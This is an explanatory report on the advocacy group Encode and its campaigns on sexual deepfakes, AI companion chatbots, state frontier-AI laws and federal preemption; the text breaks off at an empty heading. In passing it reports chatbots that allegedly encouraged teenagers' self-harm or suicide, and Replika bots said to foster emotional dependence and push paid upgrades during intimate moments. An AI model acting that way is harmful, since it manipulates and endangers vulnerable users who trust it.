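# Encode's use of child safety in AI regulation: deepfakes, AI companions and catastrophic risk

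## What is Encode, and why does it work on both child safety and catastrophic risk?

Encode is an American advocacy group that campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in July 2020, at age 15. It now has ten staff, seven of them in Washington, and works on issues that usually have separate campaigners. To protect children and teenagers, Encode has fought sexual deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered intimate images of real people, made or shared without consent) and pressed for limits on AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. It also helps pass laws against catastrophic risk, which is the risk of mass harm from AI, either because people misuse it, for instance to build a bioweapon, or because they lose control of it.

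People who follow AI policy disagree about whether it is wise to work on both child safety and catastrophic risk. Laws that protect children are popular, and the parents and family groups who want them can be strong allies for anyone who also wants rules for AI developers. But work on companion apps takes time away from risks such as bioweapons, and legislators who have passed a child-safety law may feel they have dealt with AI. Some opponents of regulation call the concern for children a pretext.

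A Utah bill covered both child safety and catastrophic risk. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced House Bill 286 in January 2026 with Encode's support. It dealt with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training a model, according to PPC Land's *White House moves to kill Utah's AI safety bill*. Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for catastrophic risks, much as California's SB 53 already required, according to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*. Fiefia's bill would also have required plans for risks to children, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

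The White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). President Trump's administration wants a single federal standard for AI, which would require preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Encode has a lot to lose from preemption because its main successes on frontier AI are state laws. In 2025 it helped defeat a proposed moratorium in Congress that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years.

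### From bail algorithms to bioweapons

Encode Justice began by opposing California's Proposition 25, a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail statewide with algorithms that estimate how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. In Global Indian's *Meet Sneha Revanur, the Gen Z activist championing AI governance*, Revanur recalled being outraged that almost no young people were fighting the measure. Voters rejected it by about 13 points. She counts this as the group's first victory, though the group was only about four months old and probably played a small part in the statewide result.

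Encode then took up surveillance, disinformation and job loss, and grew as a student network. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice* lists over 600 members in 2023, while The Hindu reported nearly 900 across 30 countries that year. The Hindu also reported that the group modeled itself on the youth movements on climate and gun control.

Encode did not originally plan to work on catastrophic risk. In an interview recorded in May 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit concerned with AI risk, Revanur described how her view changed (Qureshi, 2026). In 2020 she expected society to give AI more and more authority, with criminal justice as her main example. She worried that people would overrate these systems and defer to biased or unreliable software because it was efficient. She still expects AI to gain that authority, but she is now afraid that people underrate what it will be able to do.

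Friends who knew of her advocacy tried to reason with her about more powerful AI but could not persuade her, because she was, in her words, "fundamentally a capabilities sceptic". Then OpenAI released ChatGPT during her first year at college. Using language models every day left her "humbled by how wrong and how dismissive" she had been, and she concluded that she would have to tolerate much more extrapolation to avoid being surprised again by the next advance.

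This is a recollection from several years after the event, for an audience that already worries about catastrophe, but it fits what she and her group said closer to the time. When Encode Justice still had local student chapters, a description of the group published by the digital-rights organisation EFF already mentioned loss of human control alongside present harms such as labour displacement. In February 2024, Revanur spoke about AI and biological weapons in The Ink's *Meet the college student trying to protect you from an "A.I. Chernobyl"* (2024) and said that politicians should not wait for a disaster on that scale before acting. The same month, the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Sneha Revanur on the Social Effects of AI* (2024) discussed what its description calls the "illusory divide between AI ethics and AI safety", which is between people who study harms such as bias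 and people who fear that advanced systems will escape control. The two groups have often treated each other as rivals for attention.

Three months later, Encode Justice put both sets of concerns into one platform. *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) made 22 demands of governments and companies, to be met by 2030. Its five authors were aged 19 to 22. It put deepfake pornography and chatbots that stand in for friends under a heading on trust and human connection, and biased algorithms in courts and hiring under a heading on rights. It later covered AI that might help someone make a biological weapon, and "rogue systems" that might attack critical infrastructure. To address these dangers, it called for a global authority over foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many other products run. It also called for national rules that would track the training of such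 models, require evaluations of the most advanced ones and make negligent developers liable.

The platform's stated principle was to "confront existing risks and future-proof for oncoming ones". It made separate demands for present and future harms, and did not use the present ones to argue for rules on the future ones. Young people wrote it about their own generation, and it did not treat children as a separate cause. Adam Billen, then a student and the group's director of policy, came closest to ranking the risks in an interview soon afterwards. He told Quach (2024), in *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers*, that deepfakes and disinformation were "the most present thing" for people his age, and he placed autonomous weapons among the larger risks of the future.

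In its first years, Encode worked on present-day harms, mostly bail algorithms, surveillance and the like. It added catastrophic risk later, which counts against any charge that it drifted from catastrophe towards easier and more popular causes. As far as the public record shows, child safety was not its original focus either, since sexual deepfakes and AI companions became prominent in its work at about the same time as bioweapons. Any drift has been away from its early work on criminal justice.

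### The present organisation

Encode Justice shortened its name to Encode around the end of 2024. Its press releases from late that year use both names and describe a youth movement of 1,300 people. On 1 January 2025, SiliconANGLE's *Encode and the ‘godfather of AI’ join Elon Musk’s bid* (2025) used only the short name, though it still called the group youth-led.

Encode replaced its volunteer network with a professional staff. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that unpaid students could produce a flood of calls to a member of Congress, but she found it hard to turn their energy into political results, and the drawbacks outweighed the gains. She also did not think she could honestly claim to speak for "the people", because public opinion on AI is so varied and often so unformed.

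Billen and Sunny Gandhi, who helped write *AI 2030* as students, now run Encode as co-executive directors. Their colleagues come largely from law and government. According to Encode's published biographies, general counsel Nathan Calvin and senior policy counsel Brian McGrail both previously worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. Seve Christian, who directs Encode's California work, was the lead legislative staffer on SB 53. Calvin and another colleague have backgrounds in biosecurity. None of the ten biographies mentions a previous job at a child-safety organisation, which suggests that Encode relies on its partners for that expertise.

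Encode's *Our values and priorities* sets out three aims: to "prevent AI-enabled catastrophe", to "keep kids and families safe online" and to "prevent extreme power concentration". On the last aim, Revanur expects, for example, that the executive branch will grasp the power of AI before Congress and the courts do, and she worries about what a president could do with that lead. The three aims don't mention courts, policing or biased algorithms, the subjects the group became known for.

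The two aims appear together on the page, but the wins Encode lists are not evenly split between them. Of the eight "recent wins" on its home page, one concerns sexual deepfakes, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act. Three are state laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and Illinois. The other four are the defeat of the moratorium, changes to OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, a rule on AI in nuclear weapons launches and a direction to the Pentagon's research agency on AI reliability. The list shows what Encode wants to be known for, but it is a poor guide to how staff spend their time because it leaves out failed bills and unfinished campaigns.

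Encode's funding has changed along with its work. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, was the main early funder according to InfluenceWatch, a site critical of left-leaning groups. Quach also reported support from groups connected to Omidyar in 2024. Encode's current list of supporters includes the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, the Archewell Foundation and the Heising-Simons Foundation, along with the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two established backers of work on catastrophic risk. The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show whether child safety funding supports the work on catastrophic risk or the reverse. Encode says it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies.

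### Power, allies and the idea of a bridge

Encode's case for working so broadly starts from its aim of "building power". Revanur told 80,000 Hours that this is a different kind of politics from the slow work of bills and hearings. She values SB 53 more for the capacity California gains by enforcing it than for the safety plans it requires, which many companies already published voluntarily. A state with trained officials can act if AI advances quickly and Congress does nothing.

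Nobody can know beforehand which efforts will work, so her maxim is "if you do everything, you will win". A staff of ten can't do everything, so the maxim can only describe an attitude. It doesn't help Encode decide what to drop, and Encode did drop its volunteers when the results seemed too small for the effort.

Encode is a small group that can attempt so much because it works with allies. Revanur describes a coalition of family-first conservatives, mothers whose children died after using AI companions, and Nashville singers and Hollywood actors who fear voice cloning. Encode brings together people who already have a stake and lets them speak, "not putting words in their mouth". She thinks this is more honest and more effective than claiming to represent the public. The approach works especially well against preemption, because people who want quite different laws can all object to losing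 the power to pass any.

Qureshi raised the concern that a coalition this wide may end up backing only what every member can accept. Revanur called the concern fair, but said that Encode keeps firm internal limits on what it will support and that trust built over a year of shared campaigns lets it change partners' minds. When a partner asks Encode to back a child-safety bill, Calvin checks how the bill would affect free speech. Revanur gave no example of a bill that Encode had turned down, so it is hard to tell how often those limits stop it from backing one.

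Observers describe Encode's combination of the two issues as more calculated than an alliance. They say it uses child safety to lead voters and legislators who care about children to accept rules for frontier AI. The technique they describe is issue framing, which means choosing which harm to put first when arguing for a policy.

Child safety is an obvious issue for an advocate to put first. Leicht, in *AI & Child Safety*, calls it a "flashpoint", where an abstract policy debate meets a harm that moves voters. In a poll reported by Transformer, 89% of Trump voters and 95% of Harris voters wanted Congress to put child safety ahead of tech industry growth. Extinction risk has mobilised fewer people. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, notes that the largest protest by the campaign group PauseAI drew about 300 people, while a petition against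 one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. The comparison is loose because signing is easier than marching, but most politicians would still notice the difference.

Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* argues, without naming Encode, that audits and transparency rules adopted to protect children could "lay the groundwork for wider action". *The AI Safety Racket*, from the partisan newsletter The Dossier, makes a hostile version of this argument that names Encode, describing the child-safety language around the Utah bill as "window dressing" for a law aimed at large AI companies.

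Encode's staff don't seem to have publicly called child safety a bridge to frontier regulation, or to have rejected that description. Encode does use the word "bridge", but to describe how it joins "strange bedfellows" across party lines. Revanur came closest when she told 80,000 Hours that bereaved mothers and others had banded together "for the cause of AI safety", which counts the mothers as allies in the wider cause. She also said that politics is "all about sequencing", but she meant turning companies' voluntary practices into law first and asking for tougher rules later. When she discussed child-safety bills and free speech, she called them goals "that we obviously value equally", which suggests she sees child safety as an end in itself.

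Encode's conduct in Utah is better evidence than any of these remarks. In the statement that TechBuzz News (2026) printed, Billen recalled the failure to restrain social media, spoke of families already suffering "AI driven tragedies" and called for steps "to protect our children". He did not mention catastrophic risk, although the bill required plans for it. This was issue framing by a senior member of staff, but it did not misdescribe the bill, which would also have required the same companies to publish child safety plans.

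## What has Encode done about deepfakes and AI companions?

Encode has achieved more on sexual deepfakes than on AI companions. It co-led a national campaign for two federal bills on deepfakes, one of which is now law. Its main action on companions was a complaint to a federal agency about a single app, and its published lists of achievements include no law specifically about AI companions.

### The two deepfake bills

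Until recently, making a convincing sexual deepfake took hundreds of pictures of the victim and a lot of technical skill. By 2024 one clothed photograph and a free website were enough, as Encode (2024) and its partners told the leaders of the House of Representatives. Some of the victims are schoolchildren. Greeno (2025) describes a case at Aledo High School in North Texas, where one student targeted nine girls.

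Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or fake. The Act therefore also covers "revenge porn", where a former partner posts private pictures. *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (Reddick, Rohol and Currier Stoffel, 2025) treats revenge porn and deepfakes as part of the same problem. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a child.

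The Act also requires social networks and other sites that host users' posts to give people a way to report these images. After a valid request, they have 48 hours to remove the image and any known copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces the deadline. Victims can report a platform that misses it, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains.

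The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of deepfakes sue the people responsible in federal court, and it gives no role to prosecutors or platforms. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced it, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, leads it in the House. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a victim could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared the deepfake, asked for and received it, or kept it in order to share it. Labelling the image as fake would be no defence. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to stalking, harassment or sexual assault, and victims would have ten years to sue. Congress created a similar right for real intimate images in 2022, so the bill would mostly extend that right to deepfakes.

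Campaigners want both laws because a takedown does nothing to the person who made the image. In *TAKE IT DOWN is now in effect*, Green (2026) told supporters of a petition for DEFIANCE that "removal is not the same as justice".

### Letters, a petition and a map

Encode wrote to House leaders twice in the first week of December 2024. The Senate passed TAKE IT DOWN that week and had passed DEFIANCE in July, but both bills would lapse if the House did not vote on them before the session ended. In the first letter, Encode (2024) and 17 other signatories asked only for DEFIANCE. In the second, 34 signatories asked for both bills, including RAINN (a large organisation for survivors of sexual violence), the conservative American Principles Project and the consumer group Public Citizen.

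Encode organised the second letter with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group. This is one of the few parts of the campaign where an outside source confirms Encode's role. Axios' *Tech groups back bills to fight harmful AI imagery* (2024) named both groups as organisers, though it counted 27 signatories. The day before, the two groups had also launched a petition at StopAIFakes.com. Encode's *Petition Urging House to Stop Non-Consensual Deepfakes* (2024) predicted thousands of signatures within a week, but this doesn't show how many people signed.

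Both letters stressed harm to children. The second also appealed to regret that Congress had failed to regulate social media before a generation grew up with it. Billen later used the same argument for the Utah bill. The letters used some statistics loosely. The first said that 96% of deepfake content online is pornographic and the second, three days later, said 98%, though both cited the same magazine article. Both also reported that 15% of children knew of another child at their school who had made a sexual deepfake or been the victim of one. That figure measures how many children have heard of a case, and many of them could have heard of the same one.

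Encode also organised an event on Capitol Hill where Cruz, Durbin and Klobuchar appeared with Francesca Mani, a New Jersey teenager whose classmates had made deepfakes of her, according to Encode's list of its work. Despite the event and the letters, the House did not pass either bill in time. Both lapsed, and their sponsors had to start again in 2025.

In March 2025 Encode announced a map of deepfake incidents involving children in the United States, intended to show how common they were (Katherine He and Adam Billen, *Digital Exploitation*, 2025). The map combines news reports with anonymous reports from victims, who fill in a form giving their rough location and basic demographic details. Encode took the idea from South Korea, where a similar effort had collected more than 500 cases.

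In the news reports Encode had collected, a student typically sees an advertisement for a "nudify" app on a social network, uploads a screenshot of a classmate's post and shares the result. In one incident, students had made images of 46 girls. He and Billen also asked schools to ban sexual deepfakes explicitly in their codes of conduct and to train staff to respond, because some schools had made matters worse. Westfield High School in New Jersey, for example, had announced victims' names over the intercom.

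Encode's *Child Deepfake Incident Map* said that news outlets had documented fewer than twenty incidents, while millions of high-school students knew of deepfakes at their schools. The gap suggests that most cases never reach the press, but the map can't show how many there are, because victims have to find the form and choose to use it, and anonymous reports are hard to check. Indicator's later *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* gives a better sense of scale. It describes a map of school cases in 28 countries and calls its count far too low, because many news articles don't give the number of students affected. It also cites a UNICEF estimate of up to 1.2 million child victims in 11 countries.

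### What became of the bills

Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the spring of 2025, and President Trump signed it that May. Brookings' *Addressing overlooked AI harms beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) ranks it among the first federal laws to deal meaningfully with harm from AI. Its criminal provisions took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to prepare before their duty to remove images began on 19 May 2026.

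Encode lists the Act among its wins, and Billen's biography at Tech Policy Press credits him with "advancing" both bills through the Senate. The claim is hard to test. The letters and the petition were aimed at the House after the Senate had voted, and the House took no action on the bills that session. When the Act passed, it had a much more powerful champion in the first lady, Melania Trump. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) says she spearheaded it. Encode helped build a broad coalition early on, which may have made the bill easier to support, but it seems likely that the Act would have passed without Encode.

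Enforcement has just begun. In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The letters show that the agency is watching, but not whether victims are getting images removed in time. By July, federal prosecutors had won three cases involving nudified or otherwise manipulated images, according to the newsletter Court Watch, as summarised by Raw Story. Each offender had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the law would be as effective against a lone ex-boyfriend or classmate, a more typical offender in the school cases that Encode mapped.

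DEFIANCE is still not law. The Senate passed it again on 13 January 2026, but the House has not voted on it. *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (DeFrank, 2026) reported that in July Ocasio-Cortez blamed party politics and said her own name on the bill was holding it back. Paris Hilton, the media personality, returned to the Capitol in November to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. If the House doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse a second time.

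### The free-speech objection

Digital-rights groups, including EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), objected mainly to TAKE IT DOWN's removal requirement. A platform has 48 hours to act on a report. It risks an FTC penalty if it leaves the image up but is immune from lawsuits if it removes a lawful image in good faith, so deleting is the safer choice. Someone could therefore use a false report to remove consensual adult material, a news photograph or a satirical picture of a politician.

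Unlike the similar removal system in US copyright law, TAKE IT DOWN doesn't let the person who posted the material contest its removal or make people who knowingly file false claims liable for damages. Critics also worried about political pressure on the FTC, and Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law for himself.

Supporters answered that the Act was narrow. In endorsements published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Megan Shahi of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, praised its "targeted approach" and said it struck "the appropriate balance" in protecting victims and penalising offenders. That is a good defence of the criminal part, which has an exception for images on matters of public concern, but a weaker one of the removal duty, which has no such exception. It may be hard to learn how often platforms remove lawful images by mistake,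 because the Act does not make them publish figures on the requests they receive.

The signatories of Encode's two letters may reflect the same disagreement. CDT and Public Knowledge, another digital-rights group, signed the letter for DEFIANCE but not the one that added TAKE IT DOWN. Several education groups also signed only the first letter, so this proves little by itself, but it is consistent with the objections. DEFIANCE gives platforms no reason to delete anything, and Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* recommends it as a bill that protects victims while keeping online speech safe from censorship. But at least one digital-rights group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, signed the letter for both bills.

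Revanur has said that Encode checks child-safety bills for their effects on free speech. Neither the joint letter nor the article by He and Billen mentions wrongful removal. Campaign material seldom discusses a bill's weaknesses, so Encode may have considered the problem privately and decided that the benefit to victims outweighed it.

### The complaint against Replika

Encode spoke out about AI companions in October 2024, after the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida. His mother had sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, alleging that one of the chatbots encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Encode asked for more transparency, for investment in prevention and for companies to put users' safety first, but did not name a bill.

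On 28 January 2025 Encode, the Young People's Alliance and the Tech Justice Law Project filed a complaint with the FTC against Luka, the company that makes Replika. Replika is one of the oldest companion apps and offers its millions of users an AI friend, girlfriend or boyfriend. According to Encode's announcement, the groups relied on the section of federal law that bans unfair and deceptive business practices. This meant they didn't have to wait for Congress to write rules for chatbots.

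Part of the complaint was about advertising. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), the groups alleged that Luka promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated scientific research and used testimonials from people who did not exist. They also challenged the company's claims that Replika could teach languages and improve users' finances. They said some of the advertisements were aimed at teenagers, although the app is officially for adults.

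The groups also said the app's design made users emotionally dependent and then took advantage of that dependence. For example, Chow (2025) describes in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* how a bot sends the user a blurred "romantic" image, and clicking on it brings up an offer to buy the premium version. The complaint also alleged that bots suggested upgrading during emotionally or sexually charged parts of a conversation. Sam Hiner, who runs the Young People's Alliance, said the bots were "love-bombing" users with intimate messages early on to get them hooked. Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment.

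False testimonials are a familiar deception, and the FTC could act on them without deciding anything new about AI. The argument about design is harder to win. Many people want a companion that seems human, and some of the research Chow cites found that such apps could support their users as well as harm them. The FTC would have to decide when an appealing product becomes manipulative. Its incoming chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already written that regulators should not sort emotional responses into permitted and prohibited.

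The groups asked the FTC to investigate, but there is no sign that it has acted against Luka as a result. In September 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC opened an inquiry into how chatbots affect young people, which the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) welcomed. The FTC sent questions to seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, but not to Luka. Several teenagers' deaths had made news by then, and there is no evidence that the complaint prompted the inquiry.

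### Laws on AI companions

Legislators have since written rules specifically for AI companions, but Encode's role in this is unclear. Neither the list of its work that mentions the Replika complaint nor the eight recent wins on its home page include a bill on companions. In May 2025 it joined a declaration on AI and children's safety, according to Encode's *Digital Exploitation* (2025). It also supported the Utah bill with child-safety plans. It may have backed other bills without publicizing it, but its public record gives no reason to credit it with the laws described below.

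California passed the first major law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025. Companies that run these chatbots must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. They must also tell users they are talking to a machine if this might not be obvious. If a company knows a user is a child, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images. People harmed by a violation can sue.

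On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said that a restriction this broad could end up banning children from using such tools altogether. An earlier version had also required third-party audits of companies' safety practices, but legislators dropped that requirement before sending the bill to Newsom.

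Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act that same month. It would ban AI companions for anyone under 18, require all chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with children or urge them to hurt themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026 while bereaved parents watched, according to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). At the end of June, the full Senate had not yet voted on it.

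Critics of the GUARD Act say that it bans too much. ITIF, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, points out in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that a chatbot that shows empathy and asks personal questions might be a tutor or a coach. It also argues that the bill restricts speech and takes the decision away from parents. Age checks are another problem, because a company can't keep children out without checking adults' ages too. Supporters can reply that parents often don't know what their children tell a chatbot. That is a good argument for safeguards, but it doesn't settle whether a complete ban is better than limits and warnings.

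New York's legislature voted in June 2026 to ban AI companions for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). California chose limits instead, and on 10 September Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him advice. The law limits how long children can talk to chatbots and requires companies to have safety plans, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the child's parents and could be liable if it fails to act.

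Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, also co-wrote SB 1119. This time OpenAI supported the resulting law, saying it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools", which a ban would have taken away.

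## Has the alliance with child-safety groups helped to win wider AI laws?

The alliance has helped Encode stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. There is much less evidence that it helped pass state laws on frontier AI, and it has not yet produced a federal one.

### Defeating the moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium into a budget bill in May 2025. Encode wrote to congressional leaders in protest, along with the Young People's Alliance, the children's advocacy group Fairplay and Common Sense Media, which rates films and apps for parents. Their coalition had 77 organisations, according to Common Sense Media (2025). By late June, when the Senate was about to vote, a new version of the letter had more than 140 signatories, including the NAACP, conservative family groups, a national teachers' union and several foundations named after children who have died.

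The letter was almost entirely about children. Its examples were companions that push sexual content, deepfakes of classmates and feeds that show users videos about eating disorders. It didn't mention bioweapons or loss of control, and its closest reference to frontier AI was a mention of whistleblower protections. But the moratorium covered nearly every kind of state AI law, so arguing to keep the laws on companions also helped to keep those on catastrophic risk.

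By then the Senate had rewritten the measure to satisfy its budget rules, and it applied only to states that accepted some of the $500 million in new broadband funding. Encode AI (2025), as the group then called itself, warned in its press release that these states would also risk losing their share of an existing $42.5 billion fund.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, shared the letter on 28 June. She repeated its claim, taken from Encode's earlier campaign, that millions of high-school students knew a classmate who had been the victim of a sexual deepfake. She then agreed with Ted Cruz on a shorter, narrower moratorium. Common Sense Media (2025) rejected the deal on 30 June and complained that the senators had not consulted the group. Blackburn dropped the deal a day after making it, as Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*.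 On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Blackburn sponsored the amendment with another Republican and two Democrats, according to *Last week, the Senate helped American families protect their kids online*.

This is the best evidence that the alliance works. Senator Blackburn, whose support mattered, used the children's groups' letter and statistic, and she gave up her compromise after one of the groups attacked it. But she was also under pressure from many other people. Demand Progress' *Senate AI Moratorium Worse than House Version* describes a separate letter from more than 140 organisations, including unions and groups of tech workers. State legislators from both parties and all 50 states wrote too, although *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* lists Encode and Common Sense among the organisers of that effort. Blackburn also wanted to protect musicians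 and other creators from AI copies. The 99 to 1 vote makes the opposition look more solid than it was, since she and Cruz had agreed on a shorter moratorium only two days earlier.

Republicans tried again later in 2025 to block state AI laws, through the annual defence bill. Demand Progress gathered more than 250 organisations against the plan, including parents' groups, unions and artists. Republican leaders dropped it, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. In December Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws instead.

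Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Billen runs monthly calls to coordinate hundreds of allies against preemption. She thinks the other side has failed to build anything comparable because the White House, trade associations and individual companies can't agree on what to offer in return. But she said that people with very different goals unite more easily against "a common enemy" than behind the same proposal. The defeat of the moratorium is therefore weak evidence that the same people could pass a law on bioweapons.

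### The state laws on frontier AI

Encode has worked on four major state bills, and three became law. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and restricted their release. SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped those rules. It requires developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same requirements but gives a state agency some power to write more detailed rules. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in 2026, adds third-party audits.

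Child-safety groups are largely missing from Encode's explanations of how these laws passed. Revanur said that Encode had recruited labour unions and Hollywood actors for SB 1047. She did not mention parents or children's organisations when she explained why SB 53 succeeded, and Encode does not mention them in its published account of the bill. Some of these groups may have signed letters of support. But Encode presents coalition-building as one of its main strengths, so it would have had good reason to mention these groups if they had been decisive.

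SB 53 owed more to other causes than to the alliance. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a commission of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, which recommended transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. Those recommendations became the core of SB 53. Legislators had also grown more worried about AI after companies released reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Revanur accepted that the bill's passage "wasn't an against-all-odds victory", but argued that the fight over SB 1047 had prompted Newsom to appoint the commission and had made legislators familiar with the idea of regulating frontier AI.

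Her most specific claim about Encode is that its negotiators kept SB 53 applying to models that a company uses internally before releasing them, or never releases at all. Industry lobbyists wanted to remove these models from the bill. Employees can now warn the state about them through a secure channel. Encode could take part in the negotiations because it was a co-sponsor, a role that lets outside groups in California help negotiate a bill's text. The work called for people who knew frontier AI well, and a large coalition would not have helped much.

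In Illinois, Encode lobbied for the audits that industry had removed from SB 53. OpenAI, which had opposed audits in California, supported the Illinois bill. Revanur attributes the change partly to pressure from OpenAI's employees and outside critics. She also thinks executives had realised that fighting every rule was not working. In her view, each state that passes a law makes legislators in the next state less nervous, because they can see that a governor has signed something similar and got credit for it.

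The alliance may still have helped these laws a lot indirectly, by helping to defeat the moratorium in the Senate. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all became law after that vote, and the moratorium would have discouraged states from enforcing them. Even that benefit is uncertain, because a rich state like California could have kept its AI laws under the Senate's final version by turning down the broadband money.

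### Leicht's case for a deal

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks safety groups have learned the wrong lesson from the moratorium. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, he starts from much the same observation as Revanur, that everyone who wanted any AI law could oppose a ban on all of them. But when legislators discuss particular laws, he argues, a union can ask for a bill about jobs and a parents' group for one about chatbots, and neither has a good reason to use its influence on bioweapons.

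AI safety groups might hope to add their own clauses to child-safety bills, such as one strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI safety office. Leicht expects legislators to cut such clauses first. Supporters of a bill that is close to passing often have to give something up to win over industry or a reluctant colleague, and he doubts that child-safety groups would risk their own bill to save a clause on frontier AI.

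Political money adds to the problem. Leading the Future, a fund backed by the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, began with $100 million to spend on elections. Leicht thinks it would struggle to defeat a popular child-safety bill but could easily get a little-known clause on frontier AI removed. Child-safety groups might then decide that AI-safety groups attract powerful enemies and stop inviting them to meetings.

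Revanur is less worried about the fund. In May 2026 she said that it increasingly looked like a "paper tiger", because voters already wanted more regulation and its attacks had made some candidates better known. Soon afterwards Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act and one of the fund's main targets, lost a congressional primary in New York. The result doesn't prove her wrong, since the winner had been the favourite from the start and an opposing fund had spent heavily to support Bores.

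Leicht proposed that safety groups accept preemption of some state laws in exchange for a strong federal law on frontier AI. He thought the law should include at least light testing before release, or rules for the companies that build the most advanced models. He wanted a deal before the November 2026 midterms because he expected jobs and child safety to dominate AI politics after that.

But the alliance makes such a deal hard to accept. In *The Flood* (July 2026), Leicht argues that safety groups had tied themselves to the coalition that beat the moratorium, and that most of its members would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on frontier AI. A safety group that took the deal would lose its allies, so it has to refuse even when the terms are good. Leicht objects that nearly all the prominent safety groups made this bet, leaving few that could encourage a politician to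 try something else, though he doesn't think the bet itself was unreasonable.

SB 53 lost its audits even though safety groups had helped write it, which gives some support to his point about clauses. If negotiators cut audits from a bill about frontier AI, they would probably cut them even more readily from a bill about children. The Illinois law supports Encode's view that a clause lost in one state can come back in another.

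Encode sets limits on what it will support, such as those on free speech, and has built trust with its partners. This helps to explain how it avoids supporting bad child-safety bills. It answers other parts of the argument, but not Leicht's doubt that a partner would fight for a frontier clause when its own bill was at risk.

Encode answers his argument more directly with its point about leverage. Revanur said that opponents of preemption won't negotiate unless Congress offers something stronger than the states already have. If California had passed nothing, she argued, Congress could have offered a weak or voluntary framework and called it progress. Encode wants to prevent preemption "without a robust federal standard", but does not oppose preemption in all circumstances. Revanur wants the federal standard to go beyond the Illinois law and give CAISI enough resources.

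Encode and Leicht both accept that state laws might one day be worth trading, but they disagree about whether the terms will get better or worse. Encode expects that with each new state law, Congress will have to offer more in return for preemption. Leicht expects safety groups to lose influence as AI becomes a bigger political issue, whatever the states do.

### The offers of 2026

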